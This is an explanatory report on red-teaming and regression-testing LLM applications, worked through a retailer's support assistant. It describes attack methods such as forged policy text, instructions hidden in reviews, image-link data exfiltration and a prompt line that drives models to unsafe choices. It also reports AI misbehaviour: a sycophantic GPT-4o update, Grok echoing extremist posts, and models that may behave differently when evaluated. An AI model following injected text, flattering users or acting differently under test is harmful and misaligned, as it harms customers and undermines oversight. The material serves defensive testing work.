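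Results on prompt injection are also mixed. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in material that a model reads during a task, found that attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of cases and the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, but the small, cheap GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), based on a large public competition, found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability. GPT-5 was among the more robust models in that competition, carrying out harmful actions only 1% to 3% of the time. The two studies used different attacks and definitions of success, so a retailer choosing between versions should compare figures only within a single test.

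### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The retailer fine-tunes the model itself, so it always knows when to test. Qi and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, although less than harmful data does. Later work suggests that the choice of examples matters a great deal. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers degraded a model's safety by training it on harmless examples chosen because they resembled harmful ones in the model's internal calculations.

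In the most extensive follow-up, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models and sent them plainly worded harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank. After brief training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, it began to list the steps. A version given the same amount of training on school mathematics problems still refused.

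The share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned versions. This happened in 81 of the 90 versions trained on instruction-style data such as Alpaca, but in only 3 of the 48 trained on narrower data (mathematics problems and medical exam questions), all 3 of them versions of the same model. Some increases were much larger than 10 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fulfilled 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and between 34% and 84% after training on instruction-style data, depending on the data and the method.

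Staff help with nearly every request in past support conversations, so these conversations look more like Alpaca than like mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on them would therefore probably make the retailer's model less safe. Cao and colleagues did not test customer-service data, and a large hosted model may behave differently from the open models they used. They found that repeating the training with the same data but different random settings changed the share of harmful requests fulfilled by 5 percentage points in the median case and by up to 26. The retailer would therefore need to test the model again even after rerunning an old training job.

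A model that refuses less often after fine-tuning may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read this distinction from the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version. By the last piece of input before the answer, harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, especially in the versions that complied most. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers the compatible explanation that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that turns recognition into refusal. Other researchers blame a few unusual training examples or overly aggressive training settings. If the distinction survives, developers may be able to restore refusals without teaching the model again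 what is harmful.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI considered this behavior a possible danger to users' mental health. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

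The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update before release with automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experts also talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in a live comparison with the old one. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and OpenAI reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new features.

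The automated results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Nothing in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the numbers over the experts and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

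The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it started to restore the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. A company that tested ChatGPT every Wednesday would have tested only the earlier model, before the release and after the rollback. It would also have had no warning, because OpenAI expected the update's effects to be subtle and did not announce it proactively.

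OpenAI then changed its release process. It committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the metrics were good. It began adding sycophancy tests, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI tested at the right time, after the change and before the release. The tests failed because they did not cover the behaviour that went wrong, and because OpenAI discounted the people who had noticed it. Testing after every change would not have helped without better tests. The retailer also faces risks that its supplier is unlikely to test for. For example, a more agreeable model might give in to a customer who keeps insisting on an undeserved refund.

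### Faults in the supplier's serving system

Between August and early September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers, although Anthropic had not meant to change the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

On 5 August a routing error began sending some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

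On 25 August a bad configuration made some servers pick very improbable words. An answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious errors. At about the same time, Anthropic rewrote the software that selects each next word and removed an earlier workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. This exposed an old bug in the compiler, the program that translates software into machine instructions. The bug sometimes produced completely wrong results when the software looked for the most probable words. Anthropic corrected most of these problems between 2 and 16 September.

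Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations and initial releases to small groups. They missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the evaluation results were too noisy to reveal a small decline. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations, added tests for unexpected characters and decided to run quality checks continuously on its live systems.

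A customer would have had even less chance of noticing. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server at random, a run of 200 test prompts has a 20% chance of missing it and will hit it fewer than two times on average. If all 200 prompts belong to one conversation that stays on one server, the chance of missing the fault rises to about 99%. The result also depends on where the customer buys the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, and the stray characters appeared only on Anthropic's own service. The retailer should therefore test through the same service that handles its customers' messages. Anthropic reported a loss of quality but did not report weaker refusals, so the danger to security from such faults is a plausible inference.

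Users may also blame the model when the supplier has changed only the product around it. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Anthropic's products, which did not affect developers who called the models directly. One change, on 4 March, reduced how much the model reasoned by default before answering. Another, on 26 March, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made it forgetful and repetitive.

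The last change, on 16 April, added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with it. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of removing individual lines from the prompt, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April and promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every future change to Claude Code's system prompt.

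## What can a change to a prompt, a data source or a tool do?

The retailer's staff can alter the assistant as much as its model supplier can, by editing the system prompt, adding documents to the policy library or connecting new tools. A developer can read a prompt edit in full before release, which isn't possible with a new model, but reading the edit doesn't reveal all its effects.

A model reads its whole system prompt before every answer, so a developer who edits one line can't search for everything the edit will affect, as a programmer can search for all the code that uses a function. The model also receives retrieved documents and customer messages in the same text as the prompt. Developers label the parts, and suppliers train models to prioritize the developer's instructions. Even so, Dehghantanha (2026) warns in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on tool-using systems, that a model may treat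 text from a web page as part of its prompt.

An edit to a prompt can also contradict the developers' other instructions, even when the edited line looks correct on its own. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who changed the size of the code chunks requested in a prompt from 400 lines to 150, but left a request for the next 400 lines at the end of the prompt. In another project, a developer changed "Buy some movies" to "Watch some movies" but kept a tag that marked the action as a purchase.

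### How often prompts change, and how rarely anyone tests them

Tafreshipour and colleagues traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects up to August 2024, or about five per project. Rephrasing, formatting and spelling corrections made up 30% of the changes, and developers are probably least inclined to test these. Few changes created contradictions. A language model flagged 205 possible cases and the researchers confirmed 15, though they may have missed some that the model didn't flag.

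Developers rarely recorded their prompt changes. Only 204 of 931 commit messages, the notes developers attach to software changes, mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Tweak prompts". A retailer with similar habits would struggle to work out in October which edit had weakened its assistant in April.

Commercial prompts can change in larger steps. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared 12 versions of Anthropic's published system prompt for its Claude Sonnet models, from an archive covering July 2024 to May 2026. Anthropic added or removed an average of 1,319 words between consecutive versions. Published prompts for recent Claude models are about 3,000 words long, so a typical new version changes much of the text. Neither study found edits as frequent as the retailer's weekly ones.

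Patsakis and colleagues also sorted the text of 407 prompts, most of them leaked, into categories. About 58% of the words concerned tools and technical procedures, and about 5% concerned safety. The sorting was rough (35 of 48 checked passages were in the right category), but the gap is wide. Many prompt edits therefore probably change text that nobody considers a safety rule.

Developers rarely write tests for prompts. Tafreshipour and colleagues found usable tests or example inputs in only 7 of 101 projects whose developers had documented a prompt change. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined software for agents, which are applications that let a model take actions through tools. About 1% of the 759 test functions sampled from 39 agent frameworks and 439 finished applications tested a prompt. Among the test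 functions from the applications, about 39% tested tools and similar components.

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) found ordinary software tests in 87.3% of 157 popular agent projects, but tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks in only 5.1%. Nearly half had some kind of benchmark or evaluation, so developers seem to neglect testing for attacks more than testing the model's general behaviour.

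Part of the reason is that an ordinary test compares the output with an expected value, so it fails if the model words a correct answer differently. Open-source code also doesn't show all the testing that happens, because companies may test their prompts on private systems, and a developer who tries out a new prompt by hand leaves no test in the code.

### Experiments that change only the system prompt

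To measure what a prompt edit does, researchers can keep the model and the requests fixed. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did this with 13 models and eight kinds of system prompt, including some that prioritised direct answers and others that prioritised refusals. They asked whether a prompt makes a model better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or only readier to refuse both. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

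discriminability = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

refusal threshold = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. If a model becomes readier to refuse everything, *z*(*H*) and *z*(*F*) rise together. The threshold falls, but the discriminability stays the same.

System prompts mostly changed the models' threshold for refusing requests. The threshold averaged 0.553 under prompts that favoured answers and 0.302 under prompts that favoured refusals, and it moved in the same direction for all 13 models. At the average discriminability of about 2.37, this drop means that models refuse 81% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, but also 7% of safe requests instead of 4%. Clearer wording also lowered the threshold but had no significant effect on discriminability, which was 2.36 for vague prompts and 2.41 for explicit prompts with a fallback rule.

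Suppose the retailer tightens its prompt and reruns only its stored attacks. The assistant may look more secure just because it refuses more requests overall, including those from honest customers. The retailer can detect this only if its tests include harmless requests. The size of the effect in a real application is less certain, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested isolated instructions without tools. They also gave the three most advanced models only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the others.

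Wording seems to matter more when the prompt presents a request as already vetted. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) tested a chain in which a planning model passes on harmful tasks reworded as routine work. When the system prompt said the planner had validated the tasks, a GPT model and a DeepSeek model each complied 60% of the time. A prompt that called for independent evaluation cut this to 13.3% for GPT and 23.3% for DeepSeek. With neutral wording, the rates were 70% for GPT and 46.7% for DeepSeek. If these figures rest on 30 scenarios, as another comparison in the study did, GPT's rise from 60% to 70% amounts to three scenarios and could easily be chance, but its fall to 13.3% is much harder to explain by chance.

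A single added sentence had a far larger effect in an experiment by Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*. Each of 100 scenarios began with a log of three harmful actions, and the model then chose between two safe and two unsafe next steps. In one scenario, for example, the log showed someone buying and using a leaked exam, and the model could report it or keep using it. The added sentence said that the model's behaviour "MUST stay consistent with the strategy shown in the prior history". These are 6 of the 17 models:

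| Model | Unsafe choices without the sentence | Unsafe choices with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

The sentence was nearly harmless by itself, since no model chose an unsafe step more than 8% of the time when the log contained only safe actions. It became dangerous when combined with harmful actions recorded elsewhere in the input, and how many it took varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate of unsafe choices rose from 4% to 100% after one harmful action, while GPT-5.5's stayed at or below 3% after one and reached 76% after two.

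The retailer might add a similar line asking the assistant to treat each customer consistently throughout a conversation. A customer who had already obtained one improper refund might then get the next one much more easily, and tests that send one message at a time would probably miss this. The effect would probably be smaller than in the experiment, which forced the models to choose between four options and switched off their reasoning where possible.

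Some prompt edits do very little, even when developers add them for safety. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) added a safety prompt to 13 models in tool-using settings and found no clear effect across 20 types of attack. Prompting worked better in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), which tested harmful requests that emerge only when a model combines separate pieces of a long text. Telling the models to consider the harm of the combined information improved safety in all three, but the effect on harmless requests varied by model. A retailer that adds a warning to its prompt therefore has to measure whether the warning works.

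### The Grok incident of July 2025

A prompt can also change by accident. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that runs before the model, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update accidentally restored outdated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. One of the instructions at fault began "You tell it like it is", as quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. These instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

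Grok then praised Adolf Hitler, repeated conspiracy theories and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed undesired responses on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live for 16 hours in all, until the company disabled the account on X. People could still talk to Grok privately. That Saturday xAI apologised, said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and promised to publish the new system prompt.

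In its apology, xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). The model had not changed, but a different model might have refused to imitate extremists under the same instructions. Musk told users that Grok had been too compliant. The failure probably required both the old instructions and a model that would follow them that far.

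Several reasonable tests before release would have missed the problem. Red-teaming the model alone would not have included the old instructions. Following Sauter's advice to run tests whenever developers edit the prompt file might not have triggered a test, because xAI had changed the code upstream. Even the complete application could have passed a test that used only ordinary posts, because the problem appeared only when Grok had something extreme to imitate.

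A test that sent extremist posts through the complete updated application would have had a good chance of catching it. Even if only one reply in 100 had gone wrong, a run of 300 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one bad reply, and praise for Hitler is easy to recognise. xAI could also have compared the full text that reached the model before and after the update, much as PCI DSS requires merchants to compare versions of a payment page. This comparison needs no attacks, and a reviewer would probably have noticed instructions that the company had already retired.

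### A new document source lets outsiders in

Until now, only the retailer's staff could write to the policy library. Suppose the retailer lets the assistant search product reviews too, so it can tell customers whether a jacket runs small. The model and the system prompt stay the same, but anyone who can post a review can now attack the assistant, as in OWASP's phishing example.

A malicious review harms other customers who ask the assistant a question, whereas a customer who tricks the assistant in a chat mostly harms the retailer. The attacker also has to write the review only once. If the assistant retrieves it in 1% of 10,000 daily conversations and follows its hidden instruction in 5% of those, it misleads five customers a day until someone removes the review.

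A new source can also leak information without any attack. Dehghantanha points out that if retrieval ignores access permissions, it may return documents the user has no right to see. If the retailer connected its archive of past support conversations without permission checks, one customer's address could appear in an answer to another customer.

Rerunning the old tests would show little of this. The stored attacks all arrive through the chat window, so their success rate may not change. In the earlier notation, the new source changes the configuration *c*, but it also allows new attacks that are missing from the set *A*. To measure the new risk, the retailer has to write attacks that arrive inside reviews.

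### A new tool turns an answer into an action

Suppose the first version of the assistant could only answer questions, and staff issued all refunds. Testers found that a forged policy paragraph persuaded it to promise an undeserved refund in 5% of attempts. Staff then checked the order and refused to pay, so the testers reasonably rated the problem as minor. Later the payments team connected the refund tool, and the same attack on the same model began to pay out:

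| Version of the assistant | Attack success rate | Most that one success can cost | Expected loss from 1,000 attempts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 5% | No refund | £0 |
| Refund tool with £50 limit | 5% | £50 | £2,500 |
| Refund tool with £500 limit | 5% | £500 | £25,000 |

A test that compares success rates before and after the change would show no regression, because the rate is 5% in every row even though the harm has grown. The retailer can catch this without running any attacks by rereading its list of minor findings whenever someone adds a tool or raises a limit.

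The success rate may not stay at 5%, either. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models alone with the same models inside agent software for scientific work. PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request, succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone but on 38% to 60% when the model ran inside agent software. For GPT-6 Luna, the attack's success rate rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%. In other comparisons, some agent software made little difference, and one system, STELLA, left harmful compliance the same or slightly lower for all four models. Agent software can add instructions and control code as well as tools, so tools alone may not explain the increases.

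The retailer also has to test the ordinary code that turns the model's output into an action. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of code in 10 widely used agents. The developers' tests ran only 44% of its lines on average, ranging from 5% to 93%, and caught about a third of the faults the researchers planted in it. In the retailer's assistant, this code reads the refund request and decides whether to pay. It needs tests for negative amounts and missing order numbers, even if the model rarely produces either.

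Each new tool can open a way around the checks on an earlier one. Dai and colleagues found that 152 of their 157 projects gave the model several ways to do similar things, so a control on one might not cover the others. They flagged these for review but did not confirm them as flaws. The retailer's refund tool might reject any payment above £500, but the marketing team might later add a tool that issues gift vouchers of any value. A customer whose £900 refund fails could then try to talk the assistant into a £900 voucher. Both tools would work as designed when tested separately, so testers would have to attack the assistant with both connected.

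## At which stage of development is testing most useful?

The retailer could discover the voucher loophole by attacking the finished assistant. Someone could also have spotted it months earlier by asking what the assistant would be able to do with both tools, and that would not have taken a working model. Other flaws stay hidden until thousands of customers have used the application. As development goes on, testers can examine more of the real application but have less freedom to change it:

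| Stage | What a team can find | What it can still change | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Dangerous combinations of data and tools | Everything, including whether to build the feature | How the model behaves |
| Development | Programming errors, and attacks that work on early versions | Code, prompts and tools; the overall structure at some cost | How the finished parts work together |
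| Pre-release | Failures of the complete application | Prompts, filters and limits, and whether to release at all | What customers and attackers will really do |
| Operation | Rare failures, unexpected uses and real attacks | The same parts, but while customers depend on them | Failures that nobody notices or reports |

### Threat modelling before there is anything to attack

Threat modelling means systematically working out how someone could attack a system and what to do about it. OWASP organises it around four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto.

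*What are we working on?* The retailer's team draws the path of a customer's message through the application and notes who can write the text at each point. The drawing alone shows two gaps. The first filter checks only the customer's message, so text the application retrieves reaches the model unfiltered. The second filter checks only the final answer, and the refund tool may already have moved the money by then.

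*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes attackers by what they can reach. An ordinary customer of a retailer can paste a forged policy into its chat assistant. A customer with a script can reword that forgery hundreds of times and learn from each refusal. If the assistant searches product reviews, a stranger can plant instructions in them. An employee can edit the policy library to favour a friend, and the maker of a software package could tamper with it before the retailer installs it.

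*What are we going to do about it?* For each threat, the team can remove the opportunity, restrict it, monitor for attacks or accept the risk. The team might have the refund code look up the order and apply the refund rules itself, so that a forged policy can't affect the refund. It might also limit how many messages one account can send and require a second employee to approve changes to the policy library.

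A team can't answer the question *Did we do a good enough job?* until there is something to attack, but it can write down beforehand what would count as failure. For example, a tester can later try to disprove the statement "No message can produce a refund larger than the purchase." OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* accordingly has teams identify threats before they develop attacks.

A threat model can't show how often an attack will succeed, such as whether a forged policy will work on the LLM in 5% of attempts or 50%. It also leaves out any attack the team doesn't think of. A threat model is most valuable where the team can make an attack's success rate irrelevant.

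### Designs that make an attack impossible

If a tester attacks the assistant 300 times without success, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. A determined attacker may still succeed by trying more often or trying something different, unless the application has no way to do what the attacker wants.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, apply this idea to agents. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend agents that can do less. Their guiding rule is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to follow it:

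| Pattern | How it works | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Requests outside the list fail |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside data | Outside data can still change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The task has to split into small, independent pieces |
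| Dual LLM | One model reads untrusted text but has no tools; another has tools but never sees the text | The text can still mislead whoever finally receives it |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the data | Outside data can still change the content of an action |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the customer's message before the model writes its answer | The answer can't use details that the deletion removed |

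One of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case studies is a furniture retailer's support chatbot, which answers questions and can also file returns and cancel orders. The most obvious danger is that a customer persuades it to return somebody else's order. They handle this with ordinary access control. The customer logs in, and the model can't reach anyone else's data during that session, however persuasive the customer is.

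They then compare three designs for handling the customer's messages. A classifier could reject messages that aren't about furniture, but it makes one decision about the whole message, so an attacker can combine a question about sofas with a forbidden request. A stricter design compares each message with a list of permitted requests and runs the closest match. An attacker might still cause a wrong match, but would presumably reach only another permitted request. However, this design also turns away honest customers whose requests the developers didn't foresee. In the third design, the application deletes the customer's message after looking up the information, so hidden instructions in the message can't affect how the model writes the reply.

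The map-reduce pattern would suit the jacket reviews in the running example. A separate model call, without any tools, reads each review and must return "small", "true to size" or "large". Ordinary code rejects any other output and counts the votes. A malicious review can still add one false vote, but it can't pass on a phishing link, because a link isn't a permitted answer. However, the assistant can no longer mention that several reviewers complained about the zip.

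These guarantees cover only the route the design closes. Someone who posts 50 fake reviews can still make a jacket seem to run small, without prompt injection. A programming mistake could also let other output through, so the restriction itself needs a test. A later change can also undo the protection. For example, if the marketing team asks for quotations from reviews and a developer allows free text again, the phishing link can get through.

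The furniture case study depends on a similar condition. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider hidden instructions in the chatbot's documents unlikely as long as its search excludes product reviews. A team that writes down such conditions knows which later changes should prompt it to revisit the threat model.

The loss of usefulness is harder to judge. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss it for the chatbot only in general terms and don't measure how many legitimate requests each design would block. The retailer could find out during development by running last year's support questions through the proposed list. If the list blocks a third of them, the team may prefer a looser design with more testing.

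### OWASP's four phases

Once parts of the application exist, OWASP divides the testing into four phases. The name suggests a timetable, but the phases are closer to layers of the application, and OWASP expects teams to carry them out neither all at once nor strictly in order. For the retailer, they might look like this:

| Phase | What the retailer would test | Earliest useful moment |
|---|---|---|
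| Model | Whether a candidate model produces abuse, shows bias or gives in to known jailbreaks | While choosing a supplier |
| Implementation | Whether attackers can get past the system prompt and filters, or plant text in the retrieved documents | When a first version runs in the test environment |
| System | Whether attackers can exploit the refund tool, access permissions or outside software packages | When developers connect the tools |
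| Runtime | Whether staff approve whatever the assistant suggests, and what goes wrong when it hands a customer over to a person | In a trial with staff, and again in operation |

OWASP also divides red-teaming by stage of the model's life cycle. When a company acquires a model, it should check where the model came from and whether the files contain malware. During experiments and training, it should look for tampered data and vulnerable software components. Once the model is serving users, testers attack the running system. A retailer that calls a hosted model can't inspect the supplier's files or training data, so its early testing consists mainly of sending the same attacks to several candidate models and comparing the results.

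Findings from one layer can become tests for the next. Suppose an attacker gets the model to include an image in its answer and hide the customer's address in the image's link. When the chat page displays the image, it sends the address to the attacker's server. Testing the model alone would show that it can be made to write such links, and testing the whole system would show whether the chat page loads images from unknown servers. If it doesn't, the model's weakness is harmless for now, but the retailer should repeat the test when it replaces the chat page. OWASP recommends defences at both layers.

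The choice of tools can bias a team towards the first phase. According to OWASP, common automated tools typically specialise in standalone models or web interfaces, and many aren't directly usable in the later phases. OWASP also warns that a model can pass most of a tool's tests and still fail tests the tool doesn't include. A team that relies on such tools may therefore learn much more about its supplier's model than about its own refund process.

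### Testing the version that customers will get

Before release, the team can attack the complete application for the first time. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends holding the first exercise at this stage, and OWASP stresses that the test should cover the system "with all its components". The released version then has to match the one the testers attacked.

Teams can easily break this condition by accident. Suppose testers find that a forged policy gets the assistant to issue a refund. A developer adds a warning to the system prompt, checks that the forgery now fails, and releases the assistant. Customers then use a configuration that nobody has tested as a whole. The warning may have made the assistant refuse honest claims or weakened its response to another attack.

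The retailer should therefore save the exact prompt, model version, documents, tool settings and filter settings that the testers used, and compare them with those in the release. Some differences are unavoidable because a test shouldn't pay out real refunds, but the team can keep them small by replacing only the final payment step. Replacing the whole refund tool with a dummy that always replies "refund issued" would also remove the code that checks the order and enforces the limit.

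Filters also need testing in place because the team can't tell from separate tests how many attacks will get past both the filter and the model. Suppose the first filter stops 90% of attacks when tested alone, and the model refuses 90% when tested without the filter. If the two fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. If the same attacks defeat both, 10% get through. The retailer can find the actual rate only by sending the attacks through the filter and the model together.

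The same applies to honest customers. If the filter wrongly blocks 2% of them and the model wrongly refuses 4%, the assistant turns away between 4% and 6%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

Testing a filter by itself is still useful. OWASP notes that handwritten examples may be a more efficient way to check a content filter than trying to make a model produce something offensive. They show what the filter can recognise. Testing the filter inside the application then shows whether dangerous text reaches it, which in the retailer's design it often would not.

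### Are early flaws really cheaper to fix?

Many software engineers believe that a mistake becomes much more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a project. If this were true of LLM applications, it would be a strong reason to concentrate testing in the early stages.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation for this belief to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who reported the effect in 1976 and published the familiar cost curve in a 1981 book. The curve used data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. For the larger projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before the software was delivered, though Boehm also had data suggesting a flatter curve for small projects.

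Later writers often repeated the claim without adding evidence. Menzies and colleagues found that a 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sources for it, and only one, Boehm's book, used real project data. Four of the others were fictitious examples. Some later studies did report steep increases based on data from real projects, but that data was usually unavailable.

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time by the minute. These are the median times to find, fix and check a mistake:

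| Where the mistake arose | Found in an early review | Found in system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

Nearly all such differences in fix time were not statistically significant. The one exception was mistakes from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing. Even for the slowest tenth of fixes, the increase was far less than a hundredfold. Requirements mistakes at that level took 42 minutes in an early review and 126 minutes in system testing.

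This is good evidence against a universal rule that defects take longer to fix the later they are found, but it doesn't show that delay always adds little work. The median project had a team of six and lasted 61 days. All the projects used the Team Software Process, which emphasises early review and was developed by the employer of two of the researchers. The study also averaged the time for each task across the defects found in it, which could hide a single defect that took very long to fix.

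Most importantly for choosing a stage, the records stop before delivery, and the evidence on what happens afterwards is weaker. Menzies and colleagues cite engineers from Toshiba and IBM who told a workshop that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early in development, but the engineers didn't provide their raw data.

Neither Boehm's projects nor the 171 later ones were LLM applications, so a retailer shouldn't use either set of figures in its budget. Some fixes to its assistant would cost about the same at any stage. For example, rewriting a sentence of the system prompt takes a few minutes in either development or operation. Separating the model that reads reviews from the one that uses the refund tool may cost more later, because it affects code, prompts and tests throughout the application. Menzies and colleagues suggest that delay may still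 be expensive for basic architectural mistakes.

When the fix is a change to a prompt, checking it will probably take more work than writing it. A ten-minute edit made after a two-week red-team exercise may mean repeating much of that exercise. If the flaw has already reached customers, the damage may far outweigh the work of fixing and retesting. Finding the forged-policy attack before the refund tool goes live would therefore be just as important if the repair took ten minutes at every stage.

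Companies could determine when testing is most useful for their own applications by keeping better records. For each flaw, they would need to note when it was introduced, when it was found, how long the repair and the new tests took, and what harm it caused in the meantime.

### What only real use reveals

Tests before release mostly take place under controlled conditions, which can't reproduce the variety of real use, as Rao, Keller and colleagues point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026). Their NIST report draws on three workshops and 87 papers.

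Customers will use the assistant in ways the retailer never planned. Someone may ask whether magnetic headphones are safe to wear with a pacemaker. A test plan built around refunds and abuse wouldn't include this question, although a wrong answer could do more harm than a wrong refund. The stakes also change, one workshop participant observed, if the users turn out to be children or doctors.

Long conversations are also hard to test before release, because the number of possible message sequences grows so quickly with length. With only ten kinds of customer message, there would be ten billion possible sequences of ten messages, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Live conversations show which sequences people actually produce. For example, a customer might ask about delivery, complain, get an apology and only then request a refund.

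Real attackers also choose their own goals. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the "screenshot attack", in which a user gets a company's chatbot to write something absurd or insulting and then publishes a screenshot. The attacker gains no money or data, so a team that tests only for theft could easily overlook this attack.

Finally, heavy use after release exposes rare failures. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in a pre-release test of 1,000 conversations, but it will appear about once a day in an assistant that has 10,000 conversations a day. Tests might also miss common failures, because Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in a test.

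### What to record

A live failure is useful to testers only if they can reconstruct it. Suppose the assistant pays an undeserved refund. To find the cause, an engineer needs the whole conversation, the policy passages the application retrieved, the refund request the model wrote, each filter's response and the configuration in use at the time. Without the retrieved passages, the engineer might blame the customer's message for an instruction hidden in a document.

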